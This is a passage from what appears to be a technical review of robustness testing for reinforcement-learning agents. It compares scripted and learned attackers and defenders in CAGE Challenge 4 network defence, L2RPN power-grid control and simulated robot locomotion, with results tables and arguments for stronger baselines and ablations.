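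Masukawa and colleagues built such an attacker from language models. One model summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program. In Challenge 4, this program replaces the standard attacker's action probabilities, its priorities among machines, and how it processes observations. Only the second model, the planner, is trained. During training, it proposes eight strategies for the same summary, and each resulting program runs against a fixed defender. Each strategy receives a reward, calculated from the log, that increases with access gained and damage done. The planner then becomes more likely to propose strategies that scored above the average of the eight.

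Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each of four Challenge 4 defenders. They also tested an untrained copy of the planner, a larger model (GPT-4o) in the same role, and a conventional attacker trained with PPO. The table also includes Wrecker's scores for comparison.

| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Another H-MARL version | Independent PPO team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202.34 | −132.63 | −940.87 | −171.09 |
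| GPT-4o as planner | −351.43 | −191.56 | −844.99 | −323.91 |
| Untrained planner | −498.74 | −598.09 | −1,701.01 | −435.84 |
| PPO attacker | −311.11 | −271.88 | −314.52 | −262.13 |
| Trained planner | −2,083.68 | −849.85 | −2,241.72 | −1,716.73 |
| Wrecker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 | not run | not run |

The trained planner increases the four defenders' losses by an average of 628%. All four defenders' losses rise sharply in both points and per cent, but the average depends heavily on how well each defender did against the standard script. H-MARL Expert loses 717 more points, an increase of 541%, while the other H-MARL version loses 1,301 more, an increase of only 138%.

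Masukawa and colleagues conclude that traditional scripted attackers "entirely fail to uncover" the weaknesses their trained attacker exploits. That is hard to accept for H-MARL Expert, because Wrecker, a hand-written script with no training, does about as much damage as the trained attacker. Against KEEP, the trained attacker does almost twice as much damage as Wrecker. Part of that difference may come from the defender, because Masukawa and colleagues retrained KEEP while Rice and colleagues used the released copy. Wrecker also isn't a completely independent rival, because Rice and colleagues wrote it in the format the planner uses, and one of the planner's published strategies similarly favours machines the attacker already controls. Someone starting from scratch might not have written as good a script.

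The standard script was the only scripted attacker in Masukawa and colleagues' comparison, although their collection includes two written to cause damage. Adding those would have shown how much of the planner's advantage came from learning and how much from having damage as its goal. It would also help to run the attack trained on KEEP against H-MARL Expert, and each attack against a do-nothing policy. An attack that does similar extra damage to every defender is probably just stronger, while one that works mainly on the defender it trained against exploits a weakness particular to that defender.

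Training doesn't guarantee a dangerous attacker. The PPO attacker trained for 4 million simulated steps against each defender, over three times as many as the planner, yet did far less damage than Wrecker to both KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Against the other H-MARL version, it was weaker than even the standard script. In Cyberwheel, a different network simulator, the PPO attacker instead did slightly more damage than the trained planner, reducing the defender's score from 4,574.59 to −66.35, compared with 35.70 for the planner.

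Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *No One Architecture Fits All*, also found that results depended on the test. They compared attackers trained by reinforcement learning with attackers made from language models that had no training on the task. An attack counted as a success if it disrupted at least one machine during the episode. The table gives the best attacker of each kind over 200 episodes.

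| Network | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge 4, defended by H-MARL Expert | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0.0% | 55.0% |

On the largest network, a tester with only the reinforcement-learning attackers would have reported an attack success rate of zero and might have credited the defender, even though the language models could beat that defence. Shaikh and colleagues also recorded how far each attack got, which shows differences in where attacks failed that a success rate alone would have hidden. On the largest network, the reinforcement-learning attackers broke into a machine in every episode but gained full control in at most 3.5% of them. In Challenge 4, one language model gained full control in every episode but caused disruption in only 2%.

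This comparison does not include a scripted attacker. Disrupting a single machine in a 500-step episode is also an easy goal, and the standard script might often achieve it. Without that baseline, 78.5% could mean that the attacker is strong or that it does worse than a script that follows a fixed table of probabilities.

### The cost of an adaptive attacker

Researchers have practical reasons to keep using scripts. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) calls designing an attacker "a challenging task" and uses only the two scripts supplied with Challenge 2. These are still useful because a defender can be trained on one and tested on the other. The paper's defender scored −20.76 against Meander after training only on B-line, and −15.93 against B-line after training only on Meander. So a defender can cope with a script it hasn't trained against, though the earlier specialists often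 couldn't.

Training on several scripts is another easy option. King and colleagues found that a defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained on both Meander and B-line. McFadden and colleagues had less success in the simplified version of Challenge 2. Their defender trained on both scripts averaged −60.2 against a mixture of the two, almost the same as the −61.4 of a defender trained only on B-line. It lost fewer points to Meander than the B-line-only defender did, but about twice as many to B-line. More varied training may therefore shift a defender's weakness from one script to another without removing it.

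An adaptive attacker takes more compute than a script. Masukawa and colleagues used three high-end graphics processors and trained a new planner for each defender. But each Challenge 4 planner trained on only 2,400 episodes, or 1.2 million steps, while the retrained KEEP defender trained on 500,000 episodes of the same length. A team that can train the defender can also run that much simulation for an attacker, although the language models need additional compute that the episode counts don't include.

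Reproducibility is the more serious objection. Three runs of the full method against H-MARL Expert gave similar scores, from −843 to −856. When Masukawa and colleagues removed the step that lets the coding model repair its errors, the three runs scored −646, −741 and −1,358. Two laboratories using that version could reach very different conclusions about the same defender. The −1,358 score also shows that the full method hadn't found the most damaging attack on H-MARL Expert. A defender's score against an adaptive attacker is therefore only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

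Still, this attacker outputs a program, which anyone can save and rerun. Researchers could publish the attacks they find, with random seeds, and run every defender against the whole collection. That would keep the comparability of fixed scripts and include attacks much harder than the standard one. It would be somewhat unfair to the defenders that the attacks were trained against, so researchers would need to search for attacks against a new defender before comparing its worst score with theirs. Otherwise the new defender could rank first only because nobody had searched for its weaknesses.

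## Power grids with an opponent that disconnects lines

Entrants in the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions submit a program to keep a simulated electricity grid running for days or weeks. RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, launched the competitions in 2019, and most rounds since 2020 have included an opponent that cuts power lines. Like the standard attacker in CAGE Challenge 4, this opponent is a short fixed script. The scripted defenders are much stronger than most of those in the CAGE contests. Several have placed second or third, and the learned agents that beat them usually contain hand-written rules too.

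### How a simulated grid fails

The competitions since 2020 run on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which advances five minutes per step. Its grids consist of substations joined by lines, with generators and consumers attached to the substations. Each line has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating, and its loading is the power it carries divided by that limit. If a line's loading stays above 1 for about three steps, the line disconnects automatically and cannot be reconnected for another ten steps.

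When the opponent disconnects a line, the power takes other routes. Suppose three identical lines supply a town with 240 megawatts, and each can carry 100. Each line carries 80, a loading of 0.8. If the opponent cuts one, the other two are overloaded at 120 each, and about 15 minutes later they disconnect too. Engineers call this a cascading failure. The episode ends as soon as any generator or consumer loses its connection to the grid, so researchers often report the survival time, which is the share of planned steps that an agent completes.

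An agent can switch lines, adjust generators, or in some rounds use batteries. It can also change the topology, meaning the connections inside substations. Each substation has two conductors, called busbars, and moving some lines to the second one splits the substation into two junctions, which redirects power onto other routes. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying a generator to change its output is expensive. But the number of possible changes grows quickly with the size of the grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey with its own experiments, counts 178 ways to reconfigure a substation in a grid with 14 substations and 66,810 in a grid with 36.

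Agents can normally change only one substation and one line per step. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, describes further limits, including a waiting time before an agent can act on the same line again and a cap on how fast generators can change their output. An agent that recognises an overload may therefore be unable to fix it before the line disconnects.

### Which lines the opponent cuts

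*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent RTE used in the 2020 robustness contest. The grid has 36 substations and 59 lines, and the opponent can attack 10 lines, all of which also go out of service for maintenance. Each attack disconnects one line for four hours, and the opponent can attack only once in each 24-hour period. Each attack also uses 1 unit of a budget that grows by a fixed amount at each step, so the opponent must accumulate at least 1 unit before it can attack.

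The opponent picks a random moment in each period, then picks line i with a probability proportional to

ρᵢ / αᵢ

where ρᵢ is the line's current loading and αᵢ is its average loading over time. A line that usually runs at 0.4 and now runs at 0.6 gets a weight of 1.5, while one that always runs at 0.9 gets a weight of 1. The opponent therefore favours lines that are unusually busy. Without the division by αᵢ, a few permanently busy lines would receive most of the attacks, and contestants could prepare for those alone.

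This opponent responds to the state of the grid but does not look for a particular agent's weaknesses. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent but decided against it because they would have needed reliable and varied agents to train it against.

Other studies use simpler opponents. The one in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) picks at random from four lines in the 14-substation grid and disconnects the chosen line for four hours. A 12-hour cooldown delays the next attack.

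### A scale with do-nothing at zero

The competition score runs from −100 to 100.

| Score | What it represents |
|---|---|
| −100 | an immediate blackout |
| 0 | the do-nothing policy's result |
| 80 | completing the scenario |
| 100 | an ideal agent that completes the scenario and also minimises energy losses |

The score is based on three costs, which Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) list in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*: the energy lost as heat in the lines, the agent's paid actions, and, after a blackout, all the electricity the grid should still have delivered. The blackout cost is by far the largest, so completing a scenario always scores higher than failing it.

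This scale fixes four points, whereas a simpler normalised score fixes only a floor and a reference. Only the do-nothing point comes from a policy that people actually run. That policy also affects how much each scenario counts, because the longer it lasts, the more points each further hour of survival adds. For example, if the score rises evenly from 0 to 80 over the rest of a week-long scenario, each further hour adds about 3.3 points when the do-nothing policy lasts six days, but about 0.6 when it lasts one day.

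In practice, most of the points come from completed scenarios. The PowRL agent, from the paper of the same name (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022), completes 16 of the 24 week-long scenarios in the 2020 robustness test and scores 61.48. Those 16 scenarios account for at least 53.3 of its points.

Scores can be compared across papers only if they use the same zero point. Chauhan and colleagues also report scores on offline scenarios from an earlier 2020 contest without an opponent, where the do-nothing policy scores 50.09. That policy scores 0 by definition on the competition scale, so these results must use a different reference. The winner of the robustness contest scores 96.4 in Chauhan and colleagues' table but 71.21 in Omnes and colleagues' test without an opponent, and the higher score is not evidence of an improvement.

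### From doing nothing to expert rules

The do-nothing policy is a more reasonable baseline here than in network defence, because a healthy grid usually needs no intervention. But Chauhan and colleagues report that it survives only about 24% of the time in the 2020 robustness test.

The next simplest script reconnects every line as soon as the rules allow and does nothing else. It can't stop the cascade in the three-line example, since the attacked line stays out for four hours and the others fail within minutes. But it keeps outages from accumulating across attacks. Omnes and colleagues compared it with four leading competition entries.

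| Agent | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness contest, winner | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Robustness contest, second place | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Robustness contest, third place | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Leading entry from the earlier contest | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Reconnect-only rule | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Do-nothing | 0 | 0 |

The earlier contest had no opponent, and the entry from it loses two-thirds of its score when an opponent is added. Omnes and colleagues take this as a sign that training with an opponent helps, but they had only one such entry to test, and the teams in the later contest may simply have built better agents.

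They also measured how well each agent prepares for an attack. Grid operators follow a principle called N-1, under which the grid must keep working after the loss of any single component. At every step, Omnes and colleagues simulated the loss of each attackable line and recorded S = 1 if no other line became overloaded and S = 0 if one did. They then put the ten results in order, worst first, and added them up as

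R = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₁₀S₁₀

The weights shrink so quickly that the two worst lines account for 95% of the total weight. An agent therefore loses roughly three-quarters of the available score for a single dangerous line.

The contest winner also did best by this measure. But the reconnect-only rule did about as well as the agents in second and third place, which had scored four to five times as many points as the rule when the opponent was active. Omnes and colleagues think those agents mostly repair the damage after an attack, which this measure doesn't count. The agents' high scores are still an achievement, but they aren't evidence that the agents keep the grid in a safe state before an attack.

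A greedy script is much stronger. It does nothing while every line's loading is below a threshold, often 0.95. Once any line reaches the threshold, the script simulates every action on its list one step ahead and chooses the one with the lowest maximum loading. In van der Sar and colleagues' experiments, simulating 133 actions took about 370 milliseconds. At the same speed per action, the 66,810 reconfigurations of the larger grid would take about three minutes, more than half of a five-minute step. Entrants therefore give greedy scripts shorter lists, typically of a few hundred actions.

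Expert agents use knowledge of the grid to choose which actions to simulate. One estimates how power would shift if a line were lost, ranks the topology changes accordingly, and simulates only the most promising. Others follow rules that engineers wrote for particular situations. Whether expert agents beat a greedy script depends on the grid and on the list of actions the greedy script tries.

The choice of test scenarios can matter just as much. Chauhan and colleagues tested an expert script on two sets of 24 weeks, one hidden from contestants and one supplied to them.

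| Agent | Hidden scenarios | Supplied scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| PowRL | 61.48 | 59.69 |
| Robustness contest, second place | 52.42 | 3.96 |
| Expert script | 22.53 | 51.44 |
| Do-nothing | 0 | 0.34 |

The expert script looks badly outdated on the hidden set, but on the supplied set it comes within about 8 points of PowRL, easily beats the contest's runner-up, and is the only agent to survive one of the August weeks. The organisers generated both sets in a similar way but picked the hidden weeks to vary in difficulty. A paper that used only one set could conclude either that hand-written rules are outdated or that they are competitive, depending on the set.

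In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), Lehna and colleagues improved both kinds of agent, the rule-based one by 27%, and found that they performed similarly. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the learned agent, an extension of the robustness contest's runner-up, improved from 46.89 to 49.12, or about 5%. Omnes and colleagues report 52.42 for the original agent, which is 5.5 points above 46.89 and so a larger difference than that gain. As in the water tank, the effort put into the script affects the comparison.

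### Learned agents on the small grid

De Mol and colleagues tested scripted and learned agents in 28-day scenarios on the 14-substation grid. During development, the do-nothing policy survived 18% of the run without an opponent and 4.3% with one. The table gives survival on the final test scenarios as a percentage of the 8,064 steps in each scenario.

| Agent | How it chooses | No opponent | Opponent |
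|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | never acts | 18.9 | 4.3 |
| Greedy | simulates all actions | 95.7 | 7.7 |
| Greedy with rule | greedy proposals from each substation, a rule picks the substation | 84.8 | 7.4 |
| Single learned agent | one PPO network | 83.6 | 6.4 |
| Greedy with learned coordinator | greedy proposals, a network picks one | 97.4 | 11.5 |
| Fully learned team | networks propose, another network picks one | 93.1 | 13.9 |

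The opponent reverses some of these results. The greedy script beats the fully learned team by a small margin when there is no opponent, but the team survives almost twice as long as the script when there is one. A greedy script looks only one step ahead, so it may fix an overload in a way that leaves the grid vulnerable to the next attack. A trained agent can learn to avoid this.

None of the agents survives long. Even the fully learned team lasts less than four days out of 28 on average, and its survival time varies between scenarios by nearly as much as its average. Its lead over the greedy script is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the test covers about 200 scenarios.

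The selection of training runs is a greater concern. For each learned agent, the table shows the run that did best on separate validation scenarios, while there was no such choice of runs for the scripts. For the greedy agent with a learned coordinator, only two of the ten training runs with the opponent finished, and the runs fell into two groups, one much better than the other.

Van der Sar and colleagues, working on the same grid, found no learned agent that beat their greedy script. The script survived 100% of the steps without an opponent and 9.0% with one. They combined the best settings from all their experiments to build two improved PPO agents, one for each condition, which survived 96.9% and 8.6% respectively. In both studies, a single network fell short of greedy simulation, and de Mol and colleagues' work suggests that dividing the task among several networks may be one way to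 overcome this.

### What the reconnection rule contributes

All agents in de Mol and colleagues' study reconnect lines automatically, as do most competition entries since 2020. Van der Sar and colleagues measured the effect of this rule by switching it on and off, both in training and in the final test. Each figure is the percentage of steps survived, averaged over five trained networks.

| Network | Tested without rule | Tested with rule |
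|---|---|---|
| No opponent in the test; trained with rule | 90.4 | 87.3 |
| Opponent in the test; trained with rule but no opponent | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Opponent in the test; trained with rule and opponent | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Opponent in the test; trained with opponent but no rule | 3.8 | 5.5 |

Without an opponent, the rule makes no real difference, because lines rarely disconnect. A trained agent used the rule less than once in 200 episodes, so the 3-point gap in the first row is probably noise. With an opponent, agents used it three or four times per episode, and the rule roughly doubled the survival time of the networks trained with it.

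The reconnect-only rule helps wherever something takes lines out of service, even without an opponent. In Omnes and colleagues' test without one, the rule scored 25.75, probably because that larger grid has planned maintenance, which the small grid lacks.

In van der Sar and colleagues' study, the do-nothing policy survives 1.9% of the steps with the opponent. The network in the second row survives 4.7%, a lead of 2.8 percentage points, but it loses 2.3 of those points when the rule is off. A reader who saw only the two survival figures would credit the network with a lead that depends mostly on one hand-written rule.

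But as with the busy checks in CAGE Challenge 4, switching off a rule that a network has always relied on can exaggerate the rule's importance. In the last two rows, the network trained with the rule falls to 2.5% when the rule is switched off. The network trained without the rule, which had to learn to cope with missing lines, reaches 3.8%.

The comparison still lacks a do-nothing policy that reconnects lines. De Mol and colleagues may have run one without calling it that, since they say all their baselines reconnect lines automatically. Their do-nothing policy survives 4.3% of the steps with the opponent, which is over twice as long as the survey's do-nothing policy and close to the survey's 4.7% for a trained network with the rule. The opponents may differ, so this isn't conclusive, but a direct comparison would take very little computing.

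### Who gets the credit in a hybrid

Van der Sar and colleagues reviewed 26 agents and concluded that all use expert rules in some form. PowRL is a typical example. It first simulates doing nothing. If no line would exceed a safety threshold, it leaves the grid alone or moves it back towards its original topology. Otherwise, a PPO network chooses from about 200 actions that the developers selected through extensive simulation. Other rules reconnect lines after attacks and maintenance, and prevent disconnections that would split the grid.

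PowRL outscores the expert script by 39 points on the hidden scenarios. The expert script also uses different rules and actions, so the gap doesn't isolate the neural network's contribution. A fairer control would keep everything in PowRL except the network, and pick from the same list of actions at random or by greedy search.

Changing only the threshold can make the same network look competent or no better than doing nothing. Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO networks with a threshold of 0.95, then tested them at several thresholds without an opponent. The networks survived 19% of the steps at 0.8, 67% at 0.9, 87% at 0.95 and 96% at 0.99. The do-nothing policy survives 21%. The networks are therefore no better than that policy when they act at a loading of 0.8, and most of their apparent skill at 0.99 depends on the rule that keeps them from acting too often. The networks still contribute,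 because the rule alone would leave the grid with the do-nothing policy's 21%. Since good results require both the network and the rule, the credit can't be divided between them with a single percentage.

Serré and colleagues provide one of the better comparisons. Their official baseline for the 2022 competition reconnects lines, does nothing while the maximum loading is below 0.99, and otherwise uses a PPO network to adjust renewable generators and batteries. A final rule limits the size of those adjustments. They tested the baseline against the do-nothing policy and an agent that uses only the expert rules, and it did much better than either, scoring 26.80 on the final test. Part of that lead may come from having more actions available, since the rules-only agent can't adjust generators or batteries. Testing an agent with a simple hand-written rule for the batteries would show how much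 of the lead this explains.

De Mol and colleagues' results allow an even cleaner comparison. Two of their agents use the same greedy proposals from each substation, but one picks among them with a rule and the other with a learned coordinator. The learned coordinator raises survival from 84.8% to 97.4% without an opponent, and from 7.4% to 11.5% with one. Learning explains this gain, apart from any effect of how training runs were selected. Hand-written rules don't automatically improve a hybrid, since the reverse combination, in which learned networks make the proposals and a rule picks the substation, reaches only 19.0% survival without an opponent, the same as doing nothing.

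Researchers should therefore run several ablations, which remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes, before they credit learning with a high score. They should test the rules without the network, the rules with a random or greedy choice in place of the network (using the same actions and threshold), and the network retrained with each rule removed in turn. Most published comparisons include at most one of these tests.

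### Help from the simulator

Greedy scripts also benefit from a very good model of the grid, which may not be apparent from a table of scores. Grid2Op lets any agent simulate an action before taking it, using a forecast of the next step, and the greedy script does this for every action on its list. Unlike a perfect-information script, it uses only information that other contestants can see. A real operator's model would match the real grid less closely, and van der Sar and colleagues note that the demands of running simulations often force operators to rely on experience.

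Many learned agents also use the simulator. Van der Sar and colleagues list 26 agents and mark 18 as using it, including 10 of the 12 prize-winning entries. The winner of the 2020 robustness contest, for example, uses a neural network to propose a set of likely actions, simulates them, and takes the one that leaves the lines least loaded.

The proposals may not need to come from a neural network. The third-place entry in 2022 used no learning. Its developers picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, and at every step the program simulated them in combination with changes to generator output. The second-place team searched 314 topology changes and used a conventional optimiser, after failing to get better results from reinforcement learning. The winner combined learning with a tree search through simulated futures. Any agent that simulates its neural network's proposals should be compared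 with one that simulates the same number of random proposals.

Using a simulator to choose actions doesn't always improve a learned agent. Serré and colleagues trained 14 versions of their baseline and used the simulator to pick the best action the versions proposed at each step. This raised the score from 22.46 to 23.58 on the validation scenarios but lowered it from 26.80 to 24.47 on the final test.

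Researchers often argue that learned agents are faster than scripts, but speed also depends on how much an agent uses the simulator. Van der Sar and colleagues' PPO agent takes about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 370 for the greedy script. But PowRL, which does use the simulator, took 353 seconds to complete the hidden scenarios, while the expert script took 10. Researchers who claim that a learned agent is faster should report how many simulations it runs.

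The fairest comparisons between a network and a greedy script give both the same actions. Van der Sar and colleagues gave both the same nine. Without an opponent, PPO survived 56% of the steps and the greedy script 52%, so the network chose slightly better without simulating its options. With an opponent, the greedy script survived 9.9% of the steps, compared with 6.9% for a PPO agent trained against that opponent. The script needed about 31 milliseconds to run nine simulations per decision, which is negligible in a grid that changes every five minutes. Nobody tested the obvious third agent, a PPO network that simulates its own top few choices from this list.

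The best evidence for learning is therefore de Mol and colleagues' fully learned team. Its networks choose actions without simulating them, although a shared rule runs a simulation before restoring the original topology at night. Against the opponent, the team still survives 13.9% of the steps, while a greedy script that simulates every action survives 7.7%.

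## Simulated robots under sensor noise, pushes and hostile opponents

Papers on power grids nearly always report results for a scripted controller beside those for the learned ones. Tests that disturb simulated robots often omit a scripted baseline, so readers can tell which agent copes best but not whether any copes well. Researchers did include two scripts, a gait that uses no sensors and an opponent that never moves, and the results show how much readers could learn from the missing baselines.

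### Robust Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues built Robust Gymnasium as a shared robustness test with more than 60 tasks, most of them for simulated legged robots, arms and hands. The tester picks a task, a disruptor and a schedule. The disruptor can disturb the agent's observations (including the reward it sees), the agent's actions or the environment, for example by adding a second arm that gets in the way. The schedule sets whether the disruptor acts at every step or at intervals, and whether it acts during both training and testing or only during testing.

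In one experiment, a PPO agent controlled HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, while random noise disturbed its observations or its actions. Its reward fell as the noise grew, and fell faster when the agent had not been trained with the noise. OMPO, a method designed for changing environments, did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. In a task where several agents control one robot, disturbing only some of them did less harm than disturbing all. PCRPO, an agent trained under safety limits, scored higher with disturbances than without.

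All ten methods that Gu and colleagues ran use learning. OMPO's lower score could reflect a harder task, an agent that handles the change poorly, or both, since stronger gravity may slow the robot down whatever controls it. Testing a fixed gait under the same gravity and wind would help to separate these explanations, as the scripted defenders did for RandomMeander in CAGE Challenge 2. It would also show whether the disturbed agent still does better than a simple program.

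RoAd-RL, the benchmark in which one driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence, has the same gap. Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, all with learned agents. A second driving agent, trained with the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm, was also barely affected by the attacks, scoring between 1.002 and 1.004. But two defences that only smooth its recent observations cut its score to about 0.54, and a detector that replaces suspicious readings with older ones cut it to about 0.16. This agent clearly uses its observations, so its scores under attack are more informative than the first agent's, although the attacks may have been weak. Testing a script that ignores its observations would show whether the driving task requires them.

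### A gait without sensors

Raffin and colleagues wrote such a script for walking robots. It gives each joint i a target position at time t:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ is the size of the joint's swing, bᵢ is its midpoint, and φᵢ shifts the joint's rhythm relative to the others. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share these two speeds.

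A robot with n joints therefore needs at most 3n + 1 parameters: n swing sizes, n midpoints, n − 1 shifts (the first is fixed at zero) and two speeds. Swimmer, a simulated snake with two joints, needs only two parameters, a frequency of 0.62 cycles per second and a shift of 0.95 of a cycle. An automatic search finds the values by running whole episodes and comparing their total rewards. PPO's networks have about 800 times as many parameters on average, and SAC's about 27,000 times as many.

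The table gives average scores without any disturbance. The learned agents trained for a million steps.

| Robot | SAC | PPO | Oscillators, 1 million steps | Oscillators, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

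PPO has the same score and standard error for Hopper and Walker2d, so one of the entries is probably a copying mistake. SAC is clearly the best controller on four of the five robots. The script is reasonably competitive with PPO, though partly because of the knowledge built into its form. Removing the shifts between joints, for example, lowers its Swimmer score from 356 to −82.

Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the robots in four ways. They added random noise to one sensor, fixed that sensor's reading at zero, fixed it at a large constant value, and pushed the robot. Each push applied 5 newtons of force in a random direction. Pushes came on about 5% of steps, or roughly 50 times an episode. Noise and sensor failure lowered the scores of all the learned agents, and SAC's fell quickly. Only the pushes lowered the oscillators' scores.

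### What the immunity shows

Sensor faults don't affect the oscillators because they use no sensors, but their score is still a standard for the learned agents. The oscillators score 2,400 points on HalfCheetah, so an agent that drops below that when one sensor fails has lost points it could have earned without the sensor.

The script cannot show whether SAC needed that sensor for its other 8,000 points. Raffin and colleagues tested this with a second control, a SAC agent trained with noise on the same sensor. It learned to ignore the reading and still performed well. Ordinary SAC had therefore come to depend on information it didn't need, a weakness that training with noise can fix.

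The same result shows that an agent can do well by ignoring the corrupted sensor, so the test can't distinguish an agent that recognises false readings from one that never uses them. To measure whether an agent recognises false readings, a tester has to corrupt information that the task requires, such as the position of a target that moves between episodes. Pushes are a fairer comparison because they affect the robot whichever controller it uses.

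Even the oscillators rely on some sensor readings. They output target joint positions, and a small feedback controller turns these into motor torques using each joint's actual position and speed. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the robot, since real robots usually come with one. In their published example, the controller takes its readings straight from the simulator, so noise in the policy's observations does not affect it. An attacker who falsified the joint readings this controller uses could disturb the script too.

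With that reservation, the script would be a useful addition to tests in which a trained attacker falsifies the observations. Andam and colleagues report the lowest score that each of six defended agents reached under such attacks, though for Swimmer they report it for only three of the six. These attacks could not affect the oscillators, so the oscillators' undisturbed scores can be compared directly with the agents' lowest scores.

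| Robot | Defended agents' worst scores, from lowest to highest | Oscillators, 1 million steps | Oscillators, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −89 to 4,111 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 596 to 1,569 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Walker2d | 185 to 2,155 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
| Swimmer | 56 to 78 | 356 | 357 |

The two studies used different versions of these tasks, and the defended agents trained for 2 million steps, so small differences in score mean nothing. Still, the oscillators with the smaller budget would beat 15 of the 21 worst scores. They aren't a good defence because they can't recover from a fall. But a defended agent that scores below them under attack would have done better to ignore its sensors, and a table of only learned agents doesn't show this.

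Raffin and colleagues also tried both kinds of controller on a real cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. In simulation, SAC ran at 0.81 metres per second and the script at 0.55. On the real robot, SAC's speed fell to 0.04 and the script's to 0.36. The script had no built-in advantage, since both controllers sent target positions to the joints and the real motors differed from the simulated ones for both. SAC had learned jerky, rapidly changing commands that worked only in the simulator. Its training left out the usual precaution of varying the simulated robot, so the result shows that a learned gait can fail on a real robot, but not how well a carefully trained one could perform.

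### Random noise as an attacker

Random noise is the usual scripted attacker for robots. It is easy to produce and requires no knowledge of the agent, but random errors in different sensors tend to cancel out. Suppose a controller adds up 25 readings with equal weight, and an attacker may shift each of them by 0.1. If the directions are random, the typical error in the sum is 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. If the attacker shifts every reading the same way, the error is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, five times as large. Neural networks are more complicated than a sum, but an attacker that knows which direction harms the agent has the same kind of advantage, and can keep pushing in that direction at every step.

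An agent that fails under random noise is fragile, whatever else the tester tries. Passing the same test shows much less.

Gu and colleagues compared random noise with false readings chosen by a language model. The model received the robot's readings and latest rewards, and was told to disturb the readings if the reward had risen. It did more damage to a PPO agent on the four-legged Ant than uniform noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8. This is only weak evidence that the model chose its disturbances cleverly, because every value in that range is positive. The uniform noise shifts the readings by 0.5 on average, so a model that mostly picked high values would do more damage without understanding the robot. A script that always adds 0.8 would be the obvious control.

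Other attacks use the agent's own network to calculate which change in the readings would disturb its decision most. Mohan and colleagues tested FGSM, which takes a single step in that direction, and PGD, which takes ten smaller steps. These are their scores in a moon-landing game, averaged over several attack strengths, where 1 again means no change.

| Agent | Single-step attack | Ten-step attack |
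|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 |

A tester who used only the single-step attack would conclude that SAC is more robust than DQN, while one who used only the ten-step attack would conclude the opposite. The ten-step attack is more elaborate but not consistently stronger across the two agents.

### Tuning the attacker

Another problem with trained attackers is that someone must choose their training settings. Andam and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for an attack called PA-AD, which trains a policy to pick a target action for the robot, then calculates a small change in the readings that pushes the robot's network towards that action. They varied the attacker's two learning rates (six values each), its type of network unit (two), a setting that encourages exploration (three) and a limit on the size of each training update (two), giving 6 × 6 ×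 2 × 3 × 2 = 432 combinations.

They trained an attacker with every setting against each of six defended agents and listed the strongest 5% of settings for each agent, about 22. They then compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of settings on both lists by the number on either, and found little overlap. Each attacker had trained against the agent it attacked, so the low overlap shows that the strongest settings transferred poorly between agents, which is a separate problem from whether a trained attacker works against a different agent.

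Part of the low overlap could be due to chance, since a setting that produced a strong attacker with one random seed might produce a weak one with another, even against the same agent. Repeating the search on one agent with new seeds and comparing the two lists would show how much of the disagreement comes from the agents. Either way, testers can't rely on settings that worked well once to work again.

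A robustness score therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to lower it. If a fraction p of attacker settings is dangerous and the testers pick n settings at random, the probability of missing all the dangerous ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 settings, the number used in some earlier studies, this probability is 21% if one setting in 20 is dangerous and 74% if one in 100 is. Comparisons between agents are even less reliable when researchers tune an attack on one agent and reuse the settings on the rest, because the first agent then faces a stronger opponent than the others.

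The kind of attack matters as much as its settings. The study also includes two other attacks, Robust SARSA and SA-RL. Robust SARSA estimates how much reward each action leads to and looks for readings that cause bad actions. SA-RL trains a network to produce the false readings directly. The table shows the lowest score each attack caused on Walker2d for four of the six agents.

| Agent | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
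|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |

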